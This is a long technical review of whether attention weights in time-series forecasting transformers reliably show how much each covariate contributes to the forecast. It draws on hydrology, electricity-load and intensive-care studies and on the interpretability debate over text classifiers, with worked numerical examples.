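Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025), in *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, used the weights to judge data quality. They trained ten Temporal Fusion Transformers from different random starting points to simulate daily river flow in 531 US catchments, the areas of land that drain into a river. The weather inputs came from three datasets, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, each with its own version of precipitation, solar radiation, maximum temperature, minimum temperature and vapour pressure. If the weight were split equally among these 15 time-varying inputs, each would receive 0.067.

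Precipitation had the largest weights. Among the three precipitation datasets, Daymet generally ranked highest, followed by Maurer and then NLDAS. For solar radiation, NLDAS ranked highest. Rasiya Koya and Roy infer that Daymet may have the most reliable precipitation data for simulating river flow and that NLDAS may represent radiation better.

The three precipitation series are estimates of the same rain, so a model can divide its weight among them in many ways and produce nearly the same forecast. A low weight on NLDAS precipitation may mean that the data are poor, or only that the model already got most of the same information from Daymet. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could train models on one precipitation source at a time and compare their errors, or check each source against rain gauges. Rasiya Koya and Roy do neither, but they cite earlier work in which another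 type of neural network performed better with all three datasets than with one, which suggests that the sources partly complement each other.

Comparing attention weights across the ten trained models could show whether the ranking was stable. The average of their ten forecasts had a median score of 0.821, where 1 is a perfect simulation, while the best single model scored 0.798. Averaging helps when models make different errors, so the ten models were not interchangeable. Rasiya Koya and Roy plot one distribution of weights without saying which model or models it comes from, so a reader can't tell whether Daymet came first in all ten or only in some.

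Much of their confidence in the weights comes from agreement with hydrology. They expected precipitation to rank first because it is the only water entering a catchment. They explain the low weights on temperature by saying that solar radiation is a more direct measure of the energy that melts snow. This explanation came after the result, and a high weight on temperature would have been just as easy to explain, because hydrologists often estimate snowmelt from temperature.

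Agreement of this kind makes a map plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but they would still want a separate test of its faithfulness. The agreement has some value as a check, since Rasiya Koya and Roy would have had good reason to look for a fault in the data or the code if precipitation had come last. The check is weak, though, because a wrong ranking could also put precipitation first, and nobody wrote down beforehand which rankings would count as a failure. Arik and Pfister suggest that maps can build users' trust by confirming patterns that people already expect. A user who gains trust this way has learned little about questions that had no clearly expected answer, such as the relative quality of the Daymet and NLDAS inputs.

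### A university building in Palermo

One study, *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting* (Nicola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026), followed its importance chart with a test. It used a Temporal Fusion Transformer to forecast the hourly load of the agriculture department at the University of Palermo a day ahead, based on the previous 168 hours of load, six weather variables, the month and the day of the week. The model's average error on the final test year was 7.40 per cent, compared with 9.87 per cent for the next best model.

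Nicola and colleagues averaged each variable's weight over all time steps and all test forecasts. Past load had the largest average weight, and solar irradiance had the largest of the weather variables. They suggest that irradiance sums up most of the weather information. But they had removed the hour of day before training to reduce the number of inputs, and irradiance rises and falls with the sun, so the model may have used it partly as a proxy for the time of day. The averages would look the same under either explanation, but under the second, an hour-of-day column could replace much of the irradiance data.

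Nicola and colleagues then removed inputs in order, starting with the one with the smallest weight, and retrained the model each time. They always kept the month and day of the week. The error rose sharply only when they removed past load, the last input removed, and did not rise in proportion to the weight removed. They conclude that past load and the two calendar variables might be enough to match the full model. If so, irradiance had a high rank but added little predictive value. They report that their findings agree with an earlier study of energy consumption, which found conflicts between selection weights and the results of shuffling inputs.

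An importance chart can rank only the inputs a model has. The original Palermo model had no holiday flag, so no chart of its weights could show that one was missing. Nicola and colleagues found the missing covariate by examining the model's errors, then added the flag and trained a second version. Of 52 holidays over four years, the first version did worse than its yearly average on 32 and the second on 15.

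### Uses that do not require a ranking

Researchers can use attention weights without assuming that they measure importance, for example to find inputs that deserve a closer look. If a load model puts half its weight on the meter's serial number, the data may contain an error, or the model may be memorising individual customers. A surprising weight does not always indicate a mistake. In Lim and colleagues' electricity experiment, the hour of day outweighed past consumption, which could lead a researcher to ask how much of the series is a repeated daily pattern. A small weight does not rule out a problem, since an input can still affect the scores of other inputs.

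Researchers can also use attention weights to form hypotheses. The Palermo model's attention over time peaked around 11:00 to 12:00 on past days, whether it was forecasting 6 or 24 hours ahead. Even when forecasting a Sunday, it attended mainly to the preceding working days. Nicola and colleagues hypothesize that attention supplies general information about the week and that later layers adjust the forecast for the particular hour and day. Changing those layers could test this. The ranking of precipitation sources is also a starting point for an experiment.

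Comparing periods within one model is probably the best-supported use. The inputs, the softmax and the trained parameters stay the same, so a change in the weights must come from a change in the data. Lim and colleagues introduced a measure for such comparisons, and Nicola and colleagues applied it in Palermo. For two sets of weights $p$ and $q$, the distance is

$$\kappa(p, q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}}$$

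The distance between $p$ and $q$ is 0 when the two sets of attention weights are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In both studies, $p$ is the average pattern of attention over past time steps and $q$ is the pattern for one forecast. The researchers calculate the distance for each step of the forecast period, such as an hour or a day, and take the mean.

The formula works equally well for weights on covariates. In the load example, the weights on hour of day, temperature and the holiday flag were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on an ordinary day and 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 on a holiday. Multiplying each covariate's two weights and taking the square roots gives 0.404 + 0.148 + 0.245 = 0.797, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.203}$, or 0.45.

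Arik and Pfister applied the measure to the volatility of the S&P 500, a US share index, from 2002 to 2014. The distance peaked around periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. The model spread its attention evenly over the past in calm periods but concentrated on sharp changes of trend in turbulent ones.

Nicola and colleagues set the threshold for unusual days in Palermo at the 85th percentile of the daily distances, 0.51, so about 54 of the 358 test days count as unusual. They judged by eye that these days largely overlapped with the summer and winter breaks, two exam sessions and national holidays. The two breaks and two exam sessions alone cover 75 days, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the distances. The overlap would be stronger evidence if they had fixed the threshold in advance and counted the matches.

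The measure detects when the model processes its inputs differently. It does not identify the covariate responsible, because the attention weights apply to time steps that already combine all the variables. It also does not show that the model has adapted well. The attention pattern furthest from the average occurred in the Christmas period, and the original Palermo model had larger errors than usual on most holidays.

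## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

An importance chart plots attention weights, but each covariate contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector to the combined signal. Omitting the value vector can by itself change which covariate ranks first. Duplicated covariates, gates, earlier layers and the course of training can further weaken the relationship between weight and contribution.

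### The size and sign of the values

Let the value vectors be single numbers, and suppose a load model computes these weights and values for one hour:

| Covariate | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of day | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | −2 | −0.40 |
| Holiday flag | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | −0.28 |

Hour of day has the largest weight, yet temperature contributes nearly six times as much and makes the sum negative. Softmax weights are always positive, so a chart of them can't show whether a covariate raises or lowers the combined signal.

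Researchers first met this problem in language models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, $\|w_j v_j\|$, which they called norm-based analysis, and applied it to Google's language model BERT. Before weighting, the vectors' lengths had a standard deviation equal to 22 per cent of their mean in an average attention head, and ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head.

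Earlier work had found that BERT puts large weights on a separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues reported that these weights mostly multiplied short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. It was −0.06 for ordinary words, so their weights and vector lengths showed almost no tendency to rise or fall together.

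Value vectors probably vary less in length in some forecasting models. The Temporal Fusion Transformer and UniCA produce each value vector with a network that ends in LayerNorm, which keeps the lengths similar. But LayerNorm usually includes learned scaling factors, which can still make one variable's vectors longer than another's. Models with standard attention, such as iTransformer, apply a learned linear map last, as BERT does, with no later step to keep the lengths similar.

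Length is also an imperfect measure of contribution, because two long vectors can cancel, as (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0) nearly do. Contributions also depend on which point is chosen as zero. Adding 2 to every value in the table raises the total by exactly 2, because the weights sum to one. A later layer can subtract this 2 through its bias, the constant that it adds to its input. UniCA's gate has such constants ($b_4$ and $b_5$ in the formula for the GLU), so the forecast need not change. Yet the three contributions become 1.47, 0 and 0.25, and temperature appears to add nothing.

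One way round this is to drop a covariate, rescale the other weights so that they sum to one again, and see how far the average moves. Write $z$ for the full average and $z_{-j}$ for the average without covariate $j$. Since $z = w_j v_j + (1 - w_j) z_{-j}$, the movement is

$$z - z_{-j} = w_j\,(v_j - z_{-j})$$

Adding a constant to every value does not change how far the average moves when a covariate is removed. In the table, the average moves from −0.28 to −1.17 without hour of day, to 0.15 without temperature and to −0.37 without the holiday flag. Hour of day again ranks first, because its large weight on a value near zero stops temperature from dominating the average. A large weight on a small value can therefore affect the average by diluting the other covariates, but few readers of an importance chart would have that in mind.

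### A softmax has no entry for "none of these"

Softmax weights always sum to one, so when a model should ignore its covariates at a particular hour, it must still put that weight where it does not distort the forecast. Ran-Milo (2026) proves a version of this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the tokens so far at one marked position in a sequence and zero everywhere else. The first token has fixed content, and the others vary at random. The task resembles that of a module that should react to public holidays and do nothing on other days.

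He proves that any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token at every unmarked position. If it put noticeable weight on the varying tokens there, it would have to turn them into value vectors close to zero, because the output must be zero whatever those tokens contain. It would then have nothing left to average at the marked position. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must show the same pattern at some unmarked position.

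The first token receives a large weight because the weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. This model solves the task exactly with no weight on the first token. His theorems cover models built only from attention layers. He notes that models with gated attention do not develop the large first-token weight.

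Chronos-2 has a special sink token, but UniCA's pooling step has no fixed token like it. UniCA's adapter could instead use a covariate as the sink if its value vector hardly varies. A holiday flag would work well, and it might then receive its largest weights on ordinary days, when the forecast needs no covariate information.

UniCA can shut out the covariates with a gate that multiplies their combined signal, but the attention map does not show the gate's value. Suppose temperature has an attention weight of 0.8 on Monday, when the gate is 0.05, and 0.3 on Tuesday, when the gate is 0.9. Temperature's value is then multiplied by 0.04 on Monday and 0.27 on Tuesday. The map shows temperature's weight falling, although its overall multiplier grows almost sevenfold.

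The gate can also change how the covariates rank within a single hour, because a GLU has a separate multiplier for each entry of the vector. In a simplified case, temperature has the value vector (1, 0) and a weight of 0.8, and hour of day has (0, 1) and a weight of 0.2. A gate of (0.05, 0.9) leaves contributions of 0.04 from temperature and 0.18 from hour of day. Plotting an average gate value beside the weights would not show this change. It is more informative to report each covariate's contribution after the gate, together with the length of the gated covariate signal divided by the length of the target's own token.

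### Duplicates share their weight

If temperature has a score of 2 and the holiday flag a score of 0, softmax gives temperature a weight of $e^2/(e^2 + 1) = 0.88$. Adding an exact copy of the temperature series, with the same score, gives each copy a weight of $e^2/(2e^2 + 1) = 0.47$ and reduces the holiday flag's weight from 0.12 to 0.06. The original temperature series now has about half its former weight, although the model has lost no information about temperature and gives it more weight in total, 0.94.

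Adding a copy of a covariate can change the order of the bars only if retraining changes the scores, because the ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose temperature has a score of 2 and hour of day has a score of 1.5, which gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. After a copy of temperature is added, retraining can lower the score of each temperature series by $\ln 2$, to 1.31. The weights become 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, so hour of day now has the largest weight, even though the weighted average is exactly the same as before.

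Weights of 0.60 and 0.02 on the two copies would give the same average as an equal split, but a reader would take one copy for a strong predictor and the other for noise. The three estimates of the same rain in the river-flow study come close to this case.

In *OmniTFT*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) extend the Temporal Fusion Transformer to forecast vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care, using inputs that include 172 laboratory measurements, many of which rise and fall together. They warn that such collinear inputs "diffuse temporal selection weight" and interfere with the attention layers that follow. To counter this, they add up the selection weights within three groups of inputs and apply a training penalty that pushes the model to concentrate on one group at each time step.

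The groups are based on input type, which Xu and colleagues label unknown, known or observed, rather than on correlation. If two nearly identical blood tests in one group have weights of 0.30 and 0.30, or 0.55 and 0.05, the group's total is 0.60 either way, so the penalty is the same. The penalty therefore doesn't determine how the model divides weight among correlated tests. It has no effect for the forecast period, because every future input belongs to the known group, which always holds the whole weight. Xu and colleagues write that attention weights indicate "observation priority, not causal importance".

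Summing weights over groups would help readers if each group contained series that duplicate one another, so that all the temperature readings, for example, shared one bar. Another option is to remove duplicates before training. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) dropped one variable from every pair with an absolute correlation of at least 0.85, cutting their 75 variables to 72. Checking only pairs misses a variable that several others jointly determine, such as a total supplied along with its parts.

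### Different weights can give the same output

Different weights can give the same average even when no covariates are exact copies. Suppose three covariates have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) all give an average of 2. Anything the model computes from this average is the same in all four cases, whether the second covariate has all the weight or none.

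The condition for this is easy to derive. Let $w$ and $w'$ be two sets of weights with the same output, and let $d = w - w'$. Both sets sum to one, so

$$\sum_j d_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j d_j v_j = 0$$

Value vectors are called affinely dependent if some non-zero $d$ satisfies both equations. Conversely, if such a $d$ exists, adding a small multiple of it to $w$ changes neither the sum of the weights nor the output. The weights also stay positive, because every softmax weight starts above zero. In the example, $d = (1, -2, 1)$, and adding $0.3d$ to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5).

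Two value vectors are dependent only if they are identical, three only if they lie on one line, and four only if they lie in one plane. More than $m + 1$ vectors of $m$ numbers each are always dependent. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved this last result for transformers in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so for any passage of 66 tokens or more, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output.

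The objection that different weights can produce the same output is weaker for covariates. According to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), the output determines the weights when there are no more inputs than entries in a value vector and the value vectors are linearly independent. A load model with five covariates and 64-number value vectors is far below that limit, and the value vectors of unrelated covariates would be dependent only by coincidence.

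*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* also reports that the size of the key vectors, which the model uses to compute its attention scores, strongly affects whether the attention weights are unique.

When two covariates have nearly identical value vectors, weight can move between them with little effect on the output. Moving a share $\delta$ of the weight from covariate $j$ to covariate $k$ changes the output by $\delta \|v_j - v_k\|$, where $v_j$ and $v_k$ are their value vectors. If two weather stations produce value vectors 0.01 apart, moving 0.3 of the weight from one to the other changes the output by 0.003, which is unlikely to make a noticeable difference in any later layer. In attention over time, the weights can change without affecting the output at all. A model that attends to 168 past hours with 64-number value vectors has at least 103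 independent directions in which its weights could change this way.

Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. With the values 1, 2 and 3, every set of weights that gives a weighted average of 2 reduces to (0.143, 0.286, 0.429). These corrected weights no longer sum to one, and in other examples some are negative. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as passages grew longer, which also suggests that attention weights are safer to interpret when there are only a few covariates.

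Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, modified the correction so that the weights sum to one. In the example, both (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Contrary to their claim, the corrected weights can be negative. Weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) on the same values become (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). The correction gives a unique set of weights, but it picks that set by a mathematical convention, so it may not be the set that the model computed.

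### Tokens that already contain other inputs

In models such as iTransformer, a token labelled "temperature" may hold a mixture of inputs beyond the first layer. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each token's vector was to each original word. After the first layer, the word at a token's own position accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the total sensitivity. After the last of the twelve layers, it accounted for 10.7 per cent, and for 30 per cent of tokens some other word had more influence.

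Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original inputs. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's weight matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and then multiply the layers together:

$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens, load and temperature. In the first layer, load's attention weights are 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on temperature, while temperature's are 0.6 on load and 0.4 on itself. In the second layer, load's weights are 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on temperature. A chart of the second layer suggests that the load forecast depends almost wholly on temperature. Attention rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, then multiplies the layers together. After averaging, load's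 second-layer weights are 0.55 on itself and 0.45 on temperature. In the first layer, load's weights are 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on temperature, and temperature's are 0.3 on load and 0.7 on itself. Temperature's share of the load forecast is then $0.55 \times 0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.7 = 0.37$.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the model's prediction. The rank correlation between these changes and the raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four and 0.29 in the last. Rollout raised the last layer's correlation to 0.71. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared the weights with a measure of sensitivity, and the correlation did not exceed 0.13 for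 either raw weights or rollout. They advise caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

Rollout assumes that the residual connection always carries half the signal. It also ignores the value vectors, so it has the problem shown in the first table, and it leaves out every layer other than attention. Biccari and colleagues applied rollout to transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per variable. Their models had between 3 and 20 layers and were about equally accurate. The rows of the rollout matrix converged as depth increased, and in the deepest models they were practically identical, so the matrix no longer showed differences between the tokens receiving information.

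That common row was also fairly flat. Its total absolute difference from equal shares was about 0.15, out of a maximum of almost 2, so ranking the 72 variables often meant ordering nearly equal numbers. Biccari and colleagues compared the rollout ranking with one from a gradient-based method that estimates each variable's effect on the prediction. On average, 50 to 78 per cent of the top six variables matched, depending on depth. Over all 72 variables, the rank correlation was close to zero.

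Attention weights are less reliable evidence of a covariate's contribution when they come after layers that mix covariates. UniCA's pooling step and the Temporal Fusion Transformer's variable selection come before any such layer, so the covariate labels on their weights are mostly accurate. In the later layers of iTransformer and Chronos-2, a weight labelled with one covariate may also reflect others. For these layers, Bastings and Filippova would replace attention with methods that trace the whole computation from input to output. They point out that the simplest of these, the gradient, takes one line of code.

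### What training does to the weights

Even if a weight measured contribution perfectly, training can leave a useful input with little weight. *Curse of Attention* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for attention over time. Its model forecasts the next value of a series $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by adding up many small attention units. Unit $r$ has one trainable weight $w_r$ and gives time step $k$ the score $x_n w_r x_k$. A fixed sign, $a_r = +1$ or $-1$, determines whether the unit's output is added or subtracted. In the paper's data, only the last value helps to predict the next.

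Training has been shown to push $w_r$ towards the sign of $a_r$. For a unit with a negative sign, the score of the last step is then $w_r x_n^2$, which is never positive. For the series 1, −1, 2 with $w_r = -1$, the scores are −2, 2 and −4, and the last step receives a weight of 0.002, compared with 0.88 when $w_r = +1$. On average, the units with a negative sign give the one useful time step no more weight than any useless one.

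The theorem's assumptions are narrow. Each time step is a single number, the output signs never change, and the model has so many units that training barely moves each one from its starting point. The data come from one artificial process, and the theorem concerns time steps, so applying it to covariates would be extrapolation. About half the units, those with a positive sign, do not have the problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, criticise the analysis for its synthetic assumptions. Their own theory shows that a simplified form of attention cannot beat linear regression on a standard class of series. But they remove the softmax to simplify the mathematics, so their result is not evidence about how softmax distributes weight.

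*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies a model that consists only of a softmax and its value vectors, both trainable. All inputs start with equal weights and slightly different random value vectors. The input whose value vector happens to point closest to the right direction gains a little weight. Its value vector then receives larger updates, because the size of an update is proportional to the weight, and these updates increase its weight further. With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, the leading input's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, although equal weights could have produced the same output.

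Forecasting models more often minimise a squared or similar error. For squared error, Varre and colleagues find that the weights become unequal but generally stop short of 1 and 0, because the updates shrink towards zero sooner. The weights become more unequal in problems that train slowly. The proofs assume that the value vectors are free parameters, whereas a forecasting model computes them from the covariates, so they describe a tendency that may not hold in a particular model.

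They also trained small transformers on sequences in which every token alone could identify the correct class, so no token deserved more weight than another. Yet in the model with one layer and one head, changing a single token could often reverse the prediction. This happened less as they added heads and layers. A large weight here would be a fair guide to what the model relied on, but a poor guide to which tokens were informative. Similarly, an importance chart could show one of two equally informative covariates far above the other because of the model's random starting values.

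### When the weights do track contributions

Attention weights rank two covariates' contributions correctly if the ratio between the weights is large enough. If the longest value vector in a set is $\rho$ times as long as the shortest, a covariate whose weight is more than $\rho$ times another's also makes the longer contribution. In a typical BERT head, lengths within one standard deviation of the average run from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, which makes $\rho$ about 1.6. Within that range, weights of 0.4 and 0.2 would rank two covariates correctly, but weights of 0.25 and 0.20 might not. In BERT's most variable head, $\rho$ is about 13, so one weight would have to be more than about 13 times the other to guarantee the ranking.

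The rule applies to one layer whose inputs have not yet mixed. It also requires the paper to report the gate and the chart to add together the weights of any near-duplicate covariates. Even then, it ranks contributions to one combined signal, before the rest of the network has acted on them.

UniCA's maps meet some of these requirements. The pooling step is a single layer on unmixed covariate tokens. In the first solar sample from the appendix, Covariate 18's weight of 0.8323 is 67 times Covariate 7's 0.0125, and a network that ends in LayerNorm is unlikely to produce value vectors that differ that much in length. Covariate 18 therefore very probably contributed more than Covariate 7 to the pooled signal. But the map leaves out the gate, so it cannot show how much of that signal reached the target's tokens. Readers also cannot apply the rule to Covariate 13, which has no published weight.

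## Experiments that change the attention weights

The arithmetic of attention shows that a large weight need not produce a large contribution, but finding out how often this happens in trained models takes an experiment. The researcher keeps the model and its inputs fixed, replaces the softmax weights with others, and computes the new forecast. If the original weights explain the forecast, very different weights should change it. If the forecast barely changes, a chart of the original weights is a poor account of why the model made that forecast.

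In the load example, weights of 0.665 on hour of day, 0.245 on temperature and 0.090 on the holiday flag gave the average (1.485, 0.600). Swapping the weights on hour of day and temperature changes the average substantially, to (1.065, −0.240). But with the gate at 0.05, the rest of the model receives (0.053, −0.012) instead of (0.074, 0.030), and the forecast would hardly change. The experiment therefore includes the effect of the gate, which a chart of weights omits. It measures how much one fitted model relies on its weights at one layer, not whether a covariate contains new information about the target.

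### The debate over text classifiers

Researchers argued over this kind of experiment in 2019, mostly using models that classify texts. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that read a text with a recurrent network, take an attention-weighted average of the resulting word vectors and make a prediction from it. They first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The average correlation between the two rankings ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Agreement was similarly weak between the attention weights and the change in the prediction when each word was left out in turn.

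Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights at random among the words of a text. This often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the model gave the most weight to the word "waste", but they found other weights that favored "was" and left the prediction the same. They concluded that a reader cannot treat the original weights as the reason for the prediction.

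Jain and Wallace's results varied. In hospital notes, a few words reveal that a patient has diabetes, and changing the weights did change the prediction for patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Weights and gradients also agreed more in models that did not mix the words before the attention step, with an average agreement of 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused this difference, because it lets every word influence the vector that a weight multiplies.

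Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance. They set chosen weights to zero and renormalised the rest to sum to one. Without renormalising, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. As a control, they compared the effect of removing the input with the largest weight to that of removing one chosen at random.

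Removing the input with the largest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. In a model that averages over sentences, removing only the most attended sentence changed the predicted category in 8 to 12 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, while removing only a random sentence did so in under 3 per cent. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither removal changed the category. Long texts cannot explain this result, because these models typically weighted ten or fewer sentences, about as many inputs as a forecasting model might have covariates.

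Serrano and Smith then removed inputs in ranked order until the model's predicted category changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed words or sentences before the attention step, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They concluded that attention weights are a noisy predictor of importance. The result for models without mixing is relevant to forecasting because UniCA's pooling step and the Temporal Fusion Transformer's variable selection also weight inputs that have not yet been mixed.

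In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients, but objected to their altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, without requiring the network to compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that weights can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one, and they proposed four tests.

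*Equal weights.* They trained the same models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On a task of sorting news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that the news task could not settle the debate, because changing the attention weights would not be expected to affect a model that does not need attention.

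*Different random starts.* They trained eight models from different starting values and compared the weights. The weights hardly varied on short film-review sentences but varied a good deal on notes from patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found on those notes were therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

One experiment takes the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and fixes them in a simpler model that looks at each word separately. If the weights reflect which words are useful, they should help the simpler model too.

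A trained adversary is a complete second model, trained to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On long film reviews, one such model scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. On the diabetes notes, the same setting lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. The adversary's weights were then also given to the simpler model.

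| F1 score of the simpler model with | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model on all four tasks, and the adversarial model's weights did much worse on three. Ordinary training thus puts information about useful words into the weights. But the adversarial model also confirms one of Jain and Wallace's claims, that a model can predict just as well with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should caution anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights.

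The debate's most useful contribution to forecasting is its controls, particularly random removal, equal weights and repeated training. The numerical results may not carry over, because whether the output changes with the weights depends on how much the task needs attention. Bastings and Filippova point to work in which equal weights substantially damaged a translation model, while random weights hardly affected text classifiers.

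### Tests on transformers

Forecasting transformers may often depend very little on attention. In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) replaced the attention weights in iTransformer and in PatchTST, which attends over patches of a single series. They tried zeros, an identity matrix (each token attends only to itself), equal weights, and learned weights that were the same for every input. On most datasets the error hardly changed. On electricity and traffic data, zeros made the models slightly worse, but equal weights did not.

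That experiment shows that the models can do without input-dependent weights. To find out whether a model that already has them uses them, Liang and colleagues altered the weights of a trained model:

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,\text{softmax}(S + \epsilon) + \frac{\alpha}{T}$$

$S$ contains the attention scores, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move towards equal shares. Even at $\alpha = 1$, where every token gets a weight of $1/T$, the error barely rose. Similar disturbances to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised it substantially. The method can detect when a model does depend on its weights. For example, when Liang and colleagues equalised the weights throughout an image classifier, its accuracy fell from 89.8 to 33.4 per cent.

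If iTransformer forecasts as well with equal attention weights, a ranking of its series by weight reflects differences that did not affect accuracy. The other series may still be useful, since the model with equal weights averages them all. Average error can also hide large changes in individual forecasts in both directions, so a stricter test would record how each forecast changed.

Results from language models are mixed. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the scores of function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation, before the softmax. At the strongest setting, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. The intervention did not change the behaviour of GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, seemed to harm a larger LLaMA model, and had effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly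 cancelled out. The evidence is thin, because each LLaMA result comes from two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in weight only for tokens five positions away, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The rise in weight was also small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B.

Other studies compare attention weights with the effect of removing tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that earlier attention-based methods accurately identified the text that influenced an answer for some language models but were very inaccurate for others. *Contribution Weights* (2026) ranks tokens in several ways, then removes them and measures how much a model's predictions on mathematics problems worsen. A measure that combines the weight with the length and direction of the value vector predicted the decline more reliably than the weight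 alone, as expected, since attention multiplies each value vector by its weight. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that language models with very similar attention patterns can respond differently when researchers remove parts of the input. Two load-forecasting models with similar attention charts might therefore rely on different covariates.

Another check is to change the inputs and see how the weights respond. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, did this with a model of Panama's electricity load. In the model, a single vector summarising the past week attends to 24 tokens, one for each hour of the coming day. Each token contains twelve weather values and three calendar values. When they replaced the weather values with their training averages, the weights became nearly equal, so the weights do respond to the weather.

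However, the weights do not indicate when demand will peak. Over 31 days, the median error of the forecast peak was 0 hours, while the hour with the largest weight was a median of 5 hours from the true peak and never matched it. In two further training runs, the median distance was 6 hours and 1 hour, so the mismatch varies with the random start. Akamatsu and Yamanaka note that a large weight on an earlier hour could still be sensible, because weather can affect demand after a delay. Their experiment shows that changing the inputs changes the weights, but they did not alter the weights to test whether that changes the forecast.

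### A masking test in intensive care

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, did alter them, in a forecasting model that gives each variable its own weight. Their model predicts the next measurement of each vital sign and laboratory test for patients in intensive care. It uses the latest value of every variable, the time since that measurement and the recent rate of change. For each target, one attention step averages the latest values and another averages the rates of change. The model turns each average into a correction and adds both to the target's last value:

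$$\hat{y} = x + \hat{y}_r + \hat{y}_s$$

Here $x$ is the last value, $\hat{y}_r$ is the correction from the latest values and $\hat{y}_s$ is the correction from the rates of change. In one example, a patient's last reading of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was 8.89 mg/dL. The model added 0.37 and 0.08 to predict 9.34, and the next reading was 10.39.

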